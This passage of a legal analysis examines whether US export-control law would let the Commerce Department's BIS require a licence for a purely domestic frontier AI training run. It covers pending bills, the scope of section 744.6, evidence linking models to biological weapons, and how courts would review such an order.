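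The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it in June 2026. That month Lawler submitted it again as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, the text of the House defence bill. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other measures to the final defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

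- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of some of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months;
- the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad;
- the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The AI OVERWATCH Act also includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Part of Lawler's idea may therefore become law in a different bill, but without the part that could apply to foreign engineers in San Francisco. Congress had not yet released the final text.

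None of these three measures, or the five that the experts requested, would require an American company to get a licence to train a model at home or order it to stop training one. They all target China and other foreign adversaries. Congress has had chances to consider something broader, since members keep proposing changes to ECRA. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved two bills, each by 44 votes to none, one on how agencies settle disputes over export controls and the other on how they update the Entity List.

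### Whether a bill shows that a power is missing

The argument from these bills is that BIS must lack the power they would give it, because Congress would not spend time granting a power BIS already had. Lawler told the House that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", and BIS had supported his bill.

But Congress also legislates to settle doubts about existing law. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that the law does not "explicitly cover" remote access, and McCaul complained that BIS had no "clear" authority over AI systems. Lawyers and supporters hedged similarly in 2024. The law firm Snell & Wilmer wrote in *The ENFORCE Act* that BIS "arguably lacks" that authority, and the Foundation for American Innovation said the bill "merely resolves" that BIS's authority extends to model weights.

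BIS acted without waiting for either bill. It controlled model weights eight months after the committee vote on the ENFORCE Act, and later restricted remote access by regulating the chips. These rules show that the executive branch did not accept that it needed new legislation, although its confidence does not make them lawful.

Sponsors also have a reason to exaggerate the gap they want to fill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee claimed that Americans could work in Chinese laboratories on AI systems capable of producing advanced bioweapons, "with no way for BIS to respond". But section 744.6 already allowed BIS to act if an American knew that her model was for a Chinese biological weapons programme. The claim is more plausible for a general-purpose model with dangerous capabilities and no known weapons user, and such a model is also hard to control when it is trained at home.

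Courts usually give failed bills little weight. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court called them "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. One reason it gave was that Congress may decline to pass a bill because existing law already does what the bill proposes. The members who voted on the ENFORCE Act in 2024 also had no special knowledge of what Congress meant in 2018.

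The Court has sometimes given more weight to Congress's failure to pass bills. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), one reason it ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency was that Congress had repeatedly rejected programmes like the agency's. That reasoning would be hard to apply here, because a committee approved the ENFORCE Act by a wide margin, neither chamber voted it down, and the House passed remote-access bills twice.

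The December 2022 amendment on foreign militaries and intelligence services is much better evidence because it became law. Courts normally presume that an amendment changes the law, so this one suggests that Congress saw the six subjects as real limits and added to them when it wanted BIS to do more.

The ENFORCE Act is consistent with that, but it shows only that AI was not already a separate subject, which is clear from the text of section 4812. It does not settle whether a particular training run could relate to an existing subject, such as biological weapons.

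### What an amendment would have to say

The ENFORCE Act contained most of the language Congress would need to regulate the training run in Virginia. The table shows how that language would apply to the run, assuming the model is dangerous enough to be a covered system.

| What the amendment needs | Wording in the ENFORCE Act | Effect on the training run |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a subject in its own right | Activities "relating to specific covered artificial intelligence systems" | The government need not link the model to a weapon or a foreign agency |
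| A licence requirement for training | "other activities that may support the design, development, production" of such a system | The company and its staff can need a licence to train the model |
| Coverage of unfinished models | Systems that "can reasonably be expected to exhibit" dangerous capabilities | BIS can act before the run starts |
| An express statement that no foreign element is necessary | None | The company can argue that Congress was concerned only with foreign adversaries |

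The lack of that statement could decide a lawsuit. The ENFORCE Act's stated purpose was "to prevent foreign adversaries from exploiting" American AI, and its full name included the words "Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports". A judge who doubted that Congress would use an export law to license a new domestic industry could cite both phrases as reasons to read the power narrowly.

Congress could remove most of that doubt with one sentence:

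> No United States person may begin or continue training a covered artificial intelligence system in the United States without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, whether or not any item leaves the country or any foreign person is involved.

The word "continue" would let BIS stop a training run already under way. Congress would also have to amend ECRA's statement of policy so that a company could not argue that the licence served no purpose of the Act. It would also have to say when Commerce should refuse an application. ECRA's existing "material contribution" test for weapons helps little in judging a general-purpose model. A definition based on computing power, like the Diffusion Rule's 10^26 operations, would be cruder than the ENFORCE Act's list of capabilities, but a company could tell before training whether it needed a licence.

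## Applying the power to a training run with no foreign recipient

Until Congress passes something of that kind, the government would have to fit a domestic training run into one of the six subjects in section 4812. The most promising subject is biological weapons, because Congress did not limit it to foreign weapons and because one of the main fears about frontier models is that they will help someone make one.

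Suppose an American developer is about to train its next model in its own data centre in Virginia. Everyone on the project is a US citizen, the company will sell access only to customers in the United States, and the weights will stay in the building. On the morning the run is due to start, BIS sends the company an is-informed letter under section 744.6(c)(1):

> Training your next model could involve support for the development of biological weapons. You may not begin or continue the training without a licence.

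BIS does not name a weapon, a weapons programme or a foreign customer in its letter. The company can stop and apply for a licence, or carry on and argue later that the letter was invalid.

### The case for the order

The government would probably begin with the word "foreign". In the U.S. Code, Congress put it before maritime nuclear projects and before military, security, or intelligence services, but not before nuclear explosive devices, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. Judges usually assume that such a difference is deliberate, and here it makes sense. The United States has naval reactors and armed forces, and Congress would hardly want Commerce to license the people who work on them. It has no biological weapons programme, because President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969 and the country later joined the treaty that bans them, so controlling Americans' help with such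 weapons makes as much sense at home as abroad.

BIS used even broader words in its regulation. The eCFR text prohibits support for biological weapons "in or by any country or destination worldwide". The United States is a country, and BIS treats it as one in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which places it in several country groups. The word "in" also means that the weapon need not belong to a government, so it could be one that a terrorist group is developing in a laboratory in Ohio.

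CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports part of this reading. It concluded that an American who used an AI model to develop a novel biological weapon "anywhere in the world" would already breach this prohibition.

The training run moves no goods across a border, but the fourth kind of support doesn't require that. It covers any contract, service or employment that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the development of a weapon. The University of South Florida's *Export Controls* defines development to include every stage before serial production, even design research. The weapon need not exist yet, because the definition of knowledge, which the Department of Commerce (2004) quoted in a proposal to amend it, includes awareness of a high probability of a circumstance's "existence or future occurrence".

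BIS also has an easier test to meet for this letter than for many others. The eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, for example, allows BIS to require an export licence by letter if there is "an unacceptable risk" that the item will go to nuclear activities. Section 744.6(c)(1) omits that phrase and requires BIS to say only that the activity "could involve" support. In 2022, BIS applied those words to repairs in chip factories whose products it could not trace to any weapon. The government could argue that a model that answers questions about pathogens is much closer to a weapon than a repaired chipmaking machine.

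If a judge found a gap in all this, the government would turn to the catch-all in section 4813(a)(16).

Each step has some support in the text, but the government would have to rely on several possibilities at once. It would have to argue that the training could involve work that may help develop a weapon, and that someone may one day develop that weapon.

### "Relating to specific" weapons

The developer would first object that BIS has not identified a weapon. Section 4812 covers activities "relating to specific" items on the list, and "specific biological weapons" naturally means particular weapons that someone has made or is trying to make. An engineer who repairs a machine in a missile factory is working in connection with particular weapons, but one who trains a general-purpose model may not be.

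The government could reply that "specific" introduces the list, so that the President may control activities relating to these six subjects and no others. Congress seems to use the word loosely in section 4811, where "specific activities of United States persons" apparently means selected kinds of activity. BIS has also never had to identify each weapon in its general prohibitions. If it had to, Americans could help Iran's missile programme until BIS identified the particular missile, which would be an odd result.

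That reply is reasonable up to a point. A programme can be specific even if no weapon is named, but the letter to the developer identifies neither a programme nor a weapon. The government would have to read "specific" as adding nothing, and read "relating to" broadly enough to include any product that someone might misuse. A general-purpose model relates to biological weapons in that sense, but it also relates to vaccines and tax returns. Microscopes and biology degrees would relate to both vaccines and biological weapons in the same sense.

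The government's best answer is in section 4813, where Congress told the President to require licences for activities that "may support" the development of weapons. Under that wording, Commerce needs less certainty that an activity will support weapons development, but it still isn't obvious that Commerce can act when there is no such development to support.

### The purposes of the Act

Congress also limited why the President may use the power. Section 4812 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title lets him control Americans' activities "in order to carry out the policy" in the first ten paragraphs of section 4811. The eleventh paragraph of section 4811 allows the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the other ten.

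Taken literally, that condition is almost impossible to meet, because a single control would have to restrict harmful exports, help American forces work with NATO allies, strengthen the defence industry and complement the rules on foreign investment. Few of BIS's existing rules do all of this, so a judge would probably ask instead whether the order served the policies as a whole.

The order would still fit them badly, because the company in Virginia is exporting nothing. The first paragraph limits export controls to what is necessary to restrict exports that would dangerously strengthen "any other country or combination of countries", or to restrict exports for reasons of foreign policy and international obligation.

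The second paragraph is more useful to the government because it expressly mentions US persons' activities. One purpose of controlling those activities is to control "the release of items for use in" the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction or acts of terrorism. Congress did not limit the terrorism to foreign acts. The government could argue that the company will eventually release the model's capabilities to the public, and that BIS may act before the company does so.

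But the weights will stay in the building, so the government would have to treat the model's answers to American customers as the release of an item. It could not make that argument if the company kept the model for its own research, because there would be no customers. The government might then rely on another purpose in the same paragraph, preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States, but it would be hard to explain how stopping an American company from building a powerful model does that.

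The third paragraph is worse for the government because it requires the government to evaluate how its controls affect American leadership in science and technology, and to apply the results when it imposes controls under sections 4812 and 4813, "to avoid negatively affecting such leadership". In section 4812(b), Congress also directed the President to maintain that leadership. BIS could decide that a particular danger outweighs the harm to that leadership, but it would have to show that it had considered the question. The hypothetical letter shows no sign that it did.

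Section 4812(c) is another clue. In it, Congress told the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers for the purposes of both halves of the Act, including the half on US persons' activities. That suggests Congress saw the two powers as parts of one system for keeping dangerous capabilities from foreigners. The clue is not decisive, because BIS has long regulated help that involves no item, though that help has gone to foreign programmes.

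### Whether the United States is a "country"

The developer could also argue that "country" in section 744.6 means a foreign country. The best evidence is the neighbouring prohibition on nuclear weapons, which covers work in or by any country not listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 744*. The supplement lists 22 countries, including Britain and France but not the United States, so the prohibition would apply to the United States if "country" included it.

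If "country" included the United States, an American engineer working on US nuclear warheads would be supporting nuclear explosive devices in a country that the supplement does not list. She would need a BIS licence, and BIS would have to refuse it because designing a warhead makes a material contribution to a nuclear explosive device.

The table shows what happens if one reads all five prohibitions this literally.

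| Prohibition | Where it applies | Effect on work for a programme in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Any country outside supplement no. 3 | Covered, because the list leaves out the United States |
| Missiles | Country Groups D:4 and E:2 | Not covered |
| Chemical or biological weapons | "Any country or destination worldwide" | Covered |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | Any country outside Country Group A:3 | Not covered, because the United States is in A:3 |
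| Military intelligence | Ten foreign countries | Not covered |

It is hard to see why BIS would deliberately require licences for American warheads but not for the missiles that carry them. More likely, it wrote supplement no. 3 for exporters. The nuclear export rule uses the supplement as a list of destinations that need no licence under that rule, and BIS had no reason to include the United States because nobody exports from the United States to itself.

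The government could reply that paragraph (a) prevents the absurd result. BIS's rule does not apply to an activity that another department already licenses or prohibits, and federal atomic energy law forbids private work on nuclear weapons except under government authority. That might exempt Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs American warheads, from the rule.

Even so, BIS does not seem to have written the rule with domestic weapons work in mind. It expressly allowed government employees and contractors to support foreign military intelligence as part of their official duties, but it wrote no such exclusion for the people who build American nuclear weapons. BIS is unlikely to have protected a Pentagon official helping Cambodian intelligence but overlooked the entire nuclear weapons workforce, so it probably assumed that the rule did not apply to those workers.

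The phrase about biological weapons also comes from export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended the control on exports for these weapons to "any destination, worldwide". The agency later gave the rule on US persons the same scope to match the export control. Its current export rule, *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, still uses nearly the same phrase and applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. In that setting, "worldwide" meant that exporters could no longer rely on a list of safe countries, and it probably had nothing to do with Americans helping other Americans.

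None of this rules out the government's reading. A broad phrase can cover uses its drafters did not foresee, and banning US persons from helping terrorists in Ohio is much less absurd than requiring them to get a licence to work on an American warhead. But a word normally has the same meaning throughout a paragraph, and the nuclear prohibition makes much more sense if "country" means a foreign one.

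### Knowledge of a weapon

Even if section 744.6 covers biological weapons work in Ohio, it applies only if someone is doing that work. BIS's power to send a letter refers to the defined types of support. The relevant type is work that a person *knows* may assist the development of a weapon, and the developer knows of nobody who plans to make one.

The knowledge requirement would be meaningless if BIS could satisfy it just by sending the company a letter. BIS might argue that the company has the required knowledge once it reads the letter, because it then knows that the government thinks its work may assist a weapon. But telling a company that a risk exists is different from telling it about a customer who is trying to culture anthrax.

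The 2022 notice gives the government a better argument. In it, BIS itself determined that the work "could involve" support for weapons, and Americans generally needed to know only certain facts about the factory. By the same reasoning, a developer would need to know only that it was training the model BIS had described. Its innocence would be irrelevant, although BIS would still have to explain why the training could involve the defined kind of support. In 2022, BIS could at least point to the Chinese government's weapons programmes and its policy of military-civil fusion.

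The letter would be much stronger if BIS had intelligence about a real plot. Suppose it knew that a group in Idaho had acquired laboratory equipment and that an employee of the developer had promised to give the group the new model. BIS could then identify the weapons project and explain how the training might assist it. Even then, having the police stop the plotters would be a more obvious solution than stopping the training run.

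Criminal law makes the domestic reading less necessary. Under 18 U.S.C. 175, it is a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or organisation do so. A developer that knowingly helps the Idaho group already risks serious criminal charges. BIS's rule would mostly add cases in which the developer does not know of any such group, and those cases fit the definition of support worst.

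Addressing the letter to the company also raises a technical problem. The fourth kind of support is performing a "contract, service, or employment", and a company that trains a model for itself may not be doing any of these for anyone. Its engineers are certainly performing their employment, and BIS's examples of this kind of support include buying, storing and using things. A judge might find that enough, but BIS would be safer sending letters to the engineers too.

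### What the catch-all adds

The catch-all in section 4813(a) probably cannot fix these problems. In the U.S. Code, it is the last of 16 items, after tasks such as keeping lists of controlled items, requiring licences and monitoring shipments. It allows other actions that are "necessary to carry out this subchapter", so Commerce still has to identify what in the Act its action carries out. If a training run is outside the six subjects, requiring a licence for it does not carry out the power over those subjects.

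BIS's 2021 rule on military intelligence is a weak precedent here, because section 4812 already named military intelligence. If BIS regulated the developer's training run, it would be using the catch-all to avoid the words "relating to specific", even though those words are part of the power it claims to be carrying out.

Section 4813's express power to notify US persons has the same limit, because it covers only weapons-related activities. Congress also told Commerce to carry out all 16 tasks in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and other agencies where appropriate. Kessler told the House in July that those departments did not have to approve an is-informed letter. But approval is different from consultation, and BIS would be taking an unnecessary risk if it issued a letter without either.

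### Military intelligence

The prohibition on supporting military intelligence, which BIS might try instead, covers only support for organisations in ten countries, including China, Iran and Russia. The developer has no customers in any of them.

BIS's best argument for applying the prohibition anyway is that Chinese military intelligence might break into the data centre's network and copy the finished weights, so the training "may benefit" a listed organisation. A company that had already found Chinese hackers in its systems might know that such a theft was highly probable.

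But a company does not normally perform a service for people who steal from it. If it did, every American manufacturer of fighter jets would be supporting Chinese intelligence, because China wants the designs. The risk of theft is a good reason to require better security, but it hardly justifies treating the victim as a supporter. Under this theory, the control would also not be purely domestic, since it would depend entirely on what a foreign service might do.

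If the developer's only customer were the US Army or the National Security Agency, the prohibition would not apply. BIS could not change this by amending its regulation, because the word "foreign" is in the statute, and the December 2022 amendment left it there.

### Evidence linking models to biological weapons

The government's legal arguments would be easier to make if it could show that frontier models greatly help people make biological weapons. The published evidence justifies concern, but it does not show that a particular training run will contribute to a weapon.

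BIS could quote developers' own statements. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, though it had not found that the model would do so. When it launched Fable 5 a year later, it still had an older model answer most questions about biology and chemistry.

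A developer's statement that "we cannot rule it out" is quite close to "could involve", so BIS could probably use it to meet the lowest version of its test. BIS would find it harder to show that the developer *knew* its work may assist a weapon, because a company that adds safeguards when it is unsure about a danger has not admitted that the danger is highly probable. If BIS treated such precautions as admissions, companies would have a good reason to stop publishing their safety tests.

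The best test of the practical effect is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. Some could use the internet and AI models, while the others could use only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the central part of the work, against 6.6 per cent of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

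The results for separate tasks were a little more worrying. The AI group did better in four of the five, including cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance somewhat or more than doubled it.

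Both sides could cite this trial. The developer would point out that AI did not measurably help novices finish the work, and that laboratory skill remained a serious obstacle. The government would reply that so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It would add that Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and that a trial with novices is weak evidence of how much a model might help a trained biologist. These are good objections, and I would not take the main result as reassurance about a model trained in late 2026.

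The trial's results do not give BIS positive evidence either. Participants used finished models, whereas BIS wants to stop a model that does not yet exist. The agency would have to predict what the new model will be able to do, that the company's safeguards will fail, and that someone with bad intentions and enough laboratory skill will then use it. Training is necessary for that outcome, but so is electricity, so necessity alone does not set training apart from other inputs.

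Information in a model's answers might still come within export controls. Researchers at the Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on arms export rules to assess whether public frontier models could generate information those rules would probably cover, and they write in Just Security that the concern is not hypothetical. If they are right, a company may need a licence before its model gives certain answers to foreigners. Their argument is much less useful against the company in Virginia, because answering an American customer in the United States is not an export.

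The facts that make the run domestic also weaken the case that it is dangerous. If the company kept the model for its own staff, an outsider could misuse it only by stealing the weights or recruiting an insider. If the company sold access to millions of Americans, the risk of misuse would be greater, but BIS would be worried about the sales rather than the training, and could address them more directly by limiting release, if it had the authority to do so.

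### What legal researchers have said

The Institute for Law & AI's July 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, by Bullock and colleagues, comes closest to supporting the order. After describing section 744.6 and is-informed letters, they wrote that export controls could "in theory" impose licensing requirements on activities relating to "AI creation", their term for making frontier systems. They identified the First Amendment as the main legal problem.

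The memo supports this very large claim only briefly. It does not discuss the words "relating to specific", the purposes in section 4811 or a company with no foreign customers. In its example, BIS stops a developer from making a dangerous model public. The researchers deliberately included powers that the government was unlikely to use or that would face serious legal challenges. Their short answer to whether existing law could support a complete system for overseeing frontier AI was "no".

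They thought the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence, was more useful. They suggested that the government could, in theory, allocate scarce chips to companies that met licensing conditions, or order other companies to put different work first. They considered this unlikely and more aggressive than any previous use of the Act, which was then due to expire in September 2025. But the Act applies to American industry, so the government would not have to explain how a domestic factory or data centre was connected with a foreign country.

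CSET came close to rejecting the domestic reading when it listed activities "that occur completely within the United States when no foreign persons are involved" among those that export controls "do not or could not apply to". It gave no reasons, and "do not or could not" leaves it unclear whether covering these activities would require BIS to amend its regulation or Congress to amend the statute.

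Another entry on the same list is more helpful to BIS. CSET said the controls do not cover AI development without knowledge, "or information from BIS", that it could support a weapon of mass destruction. That implies BIS can sometimes bring AI development within the rule by sending a letter. The two entries are consistent if this one refers to development with a foreign connection. The letter to the company in Virginia provides the information from BIS, but the company's activity is still purely domestic, which the other entry excludes from the controls.

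Other legal writing on AI starts from exports. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026), for instance, treats ECRA as authority to control exports of dual-use technology such as commercial AI. Neither that article nor the two earlier analyses offers a developed argument for licensing a purely domestic training run, so the government's lawyers would have to build most of it themselves.

### What a valid order could achieve

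If the order were lawful, BIS could stop the run that morning by telephone. The federal government has no other licensing scheme for AI training, and Congress would need far longer to create one.

The company could not get round the order by changing its staff, though a developer might get round a letter like the one to Anthropic that way. An employee who deliberately helped it train without a licence could be liable for aiding the violation.

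The company would not necessarily escape the restriction by moving the work abroad. It and its American staff would remain US persons in Paris, and according to CSET, the controls also affect foreigners overseas who act on a US person's behalf. A French company training its own model with French staff could continue, unless another rule restricted its chips or software. An American rival that had received no letter could also continue. BIS could avoid singling out one company by publishing a notice to every US person, as it did in 2022, but it would then have to describe the dangerous training runs in advance.

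The connection with weapons would limit what BIS could demand. A developer might remove most biological material from its training data, which could make the model safer, and ask BIS to withdraw the letter. BIS could not then keep the letter in force over concerns about cyberattacks, mass unemployment or a model escaping human control, because none of these is among the six subjects. Foreign military intelligence, which is among them, might support some controls on hacking tools, but again only if a foreign service were involved.

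BIS would also depend heavily on what the company told it. Section 4813(a) lets Commerce require information from US persons and impose compliance measures, so BIS could ask for training plans, test results and records of computing use. The power to inspect, search and seize covers controlled items, and vehicles or other conveyances that may be carrying unlawful exports. Congress did not create a system for stationing inspectors in data centres or measuring how much computation a company uses. Without reports from the company or a tip from an employee, BIS might not know that a run was about to start.

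BIS could find it harder to decide the licence application than to issue the letter. To require a licence, it has to say that the training "could involve" support for a biological weapon. Its stated test for refusing one is whether the support "would make a material contribution" to the weapon, and it can't sensibly measure a contribution to a weapon it hasn't identified. BIS might prefer to leave the application undecided while it negotiated safety conditions, as Commerce did in effect with Anthropic in June. A few weeks' delay could be as effective as a refusal if the company had thousands of expensive chips sitting idle.

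## How courts would review such an order

A developer with thousands of idle chips would probably ask a court to suspend the letter. It could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies, because Congress exempted nearly everything Commerce does under ECRA from that law.

### What section 4821 takes away

That law is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It requires agencies to consult the public before issuing most rules. It also lets a judge set aside a decision that is unlawful, procedurally defective or "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means the agency did not reason sensibly from the evidence. In 50 U.S.C. 4821, Congress exempted "the functions exercised under" ECRA's export control provisions from both the public-comment requirement and the APA's chapter on judicial review. The only exceptions concern civil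 penalties and foreign boycotts.

Because of the exemption, the developer cannot challenge the hypothetical letter under the APA. The letter would otherwise be easy to challenge, since a judge could send it back for its lack of evidence and reasoning without deciding how far section 4812 reaches.

It also loses the APA's remedy for decisions an agency has "unreasonably delayed", so it could do little if BIS left its licence application undecided for months. It could ask for a writ of mandamus, which compels an official to perform a clear legal duty, but judges rarely grant one.

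Exporters have been subject to a similar exemption for decades. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, explained that licensing decisions under the older Export Administration Act were "final and unreviewable".

A developer can still bring constitutional claims. Section 4821 does not mention the Constitution, and in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims even though he could not use the APA. A developer can also argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but courts now reserve that argument for extreme cases.

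### The Xinjiang spinning mill

Changji Esquel Textile ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the region of western China where, according to the US government, the authorities imprison Uyghurs and subject them to forced labour. In July 2020 Commerce added Changji and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List over human rights abuses. Changji denied using forced labour and sued.

Changji had a respectable argument that Commerce could not list a company for abusing human rights. In section 4813(a)(2), Congress told Commerce to list foreigners who pose a threat under one paragraph of ECRA's statement of policy. That paragraph covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear only in a later paragraph.

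Judge Gregory Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, rejected this argument for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court in Washington. He held that section 4821 barred review under the APA, and that a company making an ultra vires claim must instead show three things:

1. Congress barred review of the claim only by implication, not expressly.
2. The company has no other way to get the claim reviewed.
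3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

Changji lost on the third requirement. An agency can misread its statute badly enough to lose an ordinary APA case without violating a clear prohibition. Katsas compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass," a desperate long throw in American football.

Katsas found that Congress had not told Commerce to list companies for human rights abuses, but had not clearly prohibited it either. Since the Act's policies include protecting human rights, he thought the listing fell "comfortably" within section 4813(a)(16), the catch-all power to carry out the Act. He added that courts owe the government extra deference on foreign affairs and national security.

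A developer challenging a training order would face much the same difficulty. It could argue that Congress listed six subjects in section 4812 and that a general-purpose AI model is not one of them. But Congress did not say the list was exclusive, and a judge who followed Katsas might read that omission as allowing the order. The government would also use his reading of the catch-all to argue that stopping a dangerous training run carries out the Act's policy against weapons proliferation.

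The developer could answer that Changji disputed only the agency's reasons, because nobody doubted that Commerce could restrict exports. A training order raises the more basic question of whether Commerce has power over the activity at all. The developer could also point to the Act's strict language about purpose, though a judge might treat that as general guidance.

Katsas also doubted that an ultra vires claim can be based on an agency's violation of its own regulations. This could hurt the developer badly, because some of its best arguments depend on the wording of section 744.6, such as the argument that "country" means a foreign country, and a court might refuse to consider them. Katsas would not examine the quality of Commerce's evidence either, so the weak evidence linking a future model to biological weapons might not matter.

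The ENFORCE Act would not help the developer much either. Changji had cited a pending bill that would have added human rights to the paragraph it relied on. Katsas replied that such a bill might simply settle the dispute, and that what Congress considers after it passes a law is not a legitimate guide to the law's meaning.

His decision binds only the federal courts in Washington, so the developer could sue in Virginia instead. That would probably help little, because the Supreme Court described ultra vires review in similarly narrow terms in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

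### Loper Bright

For forty years, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give some weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since soon after the law passed.

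If a court read the statute afresh, the developer would have a good case. BIS and its predecessor have restricted Americans' activities since 1991, but their published rules have concerned help for foreign programmes, so the government could hardly claim a settled practice of licensing domestic work.

But the Court based *Loper Bright* largely on section 706 of the APA, which requires judges to decide "all relevant questions of law", and Congress exempted ECRA from that section. Katsas had also said that an ultra vires claim is harder to win than a case under *Chevron*. The end of *Chevron* therefore makes ordinary cases easier for challengers to win, but it may not help a developer that cannot bring one.

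*Loper Bright* weakens one step in Katsas's reasoning. Lawyers often argue that when Congress lists some things, it means to exclude others. Katsas gave this argument little weight against an agency because courts presumed that Congress had left unresolved questions to the agency's reasonable discretion. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in *Loper Bright*. The developer's point about the six subjects is the same kind of argument, so it deserves more weight than Changji's received, although a judge would still have to find a clear prohibition.

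### What the tariff case adds

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of great economic and political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. A plausible reading of vague words is not enough.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA, the emergency powers law that once kept the export regulations in force, did not authorize President Trump's tariffs. The government had argued that the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency included the power to tax it. The majority noted that Congress listed the President's powers in nine verbs without mentioning tariffs, that it normally grants the power to tax expressly, and that no earlier President had found a tariff power in IEEPA in almost fifty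 years.

The six Justices did not agree on the major questions doctrine, so the Court's method would help a developer in different ways with different Justices.

| Justices | Approach to the tariffs | What it could mean for a training order |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett | Rejected them on the ordinary meaning of the text and under the major questions doctrine | BIS might have to show clear authority to license domestic training |
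| Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson | Rejected them using ordinary interpretation, without the doctrine | The six subjects and the purposes of the Act might be enough to defeat the order |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito | Dissented | They might read a national security statute broadly in the government's favour |

The developer could make the same kind of argument about section 4812. Congress wrote at length about exports, reexports and foreign recipients, but never mentioned licensing an American industry that supplies Americans. No published BIS rule has used the power that way. But the statutory text favors the government more than it did in the tariff case, because Congress expressly gave the President control over "the activities of United States persons". The parties would dispute how to read the limits on that power.

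It is also unclear whether one letter would raise a major question. The government had said its tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and the Supreme Court had applied the major questions doctrine to an eviction ban worth nearly $50 billion. Stopping one company's training run would probably cost far less. The developer would reply that the principle matters more than the cost of the first order, because if BIS can require a license for any work that may one day help someone make a weapon, it can require one for the whole AI industry and much of biology.

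The bigger problem for the developer is that it would face a harder test than the challengers in the tariff case did. The government lost that case because it could not show that the statute granted the power it claimed. Under the ultra vires test in *Changji Esquel*, the developer loses unless it can identify a prohibition that the order violates, so a judge could doubt that Congress authorised the order and still let it stand.

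### The national security exception

The government could answer a major questions challenge by citing Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about telephone and internet subsidies. He wrote that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy, and should not, because Congress usually means to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility" in those fields. He thought Congress normally states any limits it wants there.

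No other Justice joined that opinion, but two joined his similar argument in the tariff case. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that argument only for tariffs, saying that the Constitution gives Congress alone the peacetime power to impose them, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". That leaves the question open for export controls.

An order about biological weapons concerns national security, so Kavanaugh's reasoning could cover it. The developer would argue that regulating a Virginia data centre is not foreign policy, even if the purpose is security. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court refused to let President Truman seize American steel mills to maintain the supply of weapons for the Korean War. But Truman claimed no statutory authority for the seizure, whereas BIS would at least be invoking a statute about controlling Americans'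 activities.

A recent case suggests that judges in Washington would be cautious. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Katsas, who also wrote this opinion, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk.

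The question was whether Anthropic posed a "supply chain risk", which Congress defined with words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Anthropic wanted the court to require a bad motive, but the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product by openly training restrictions into it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company open about its safety restrictions.

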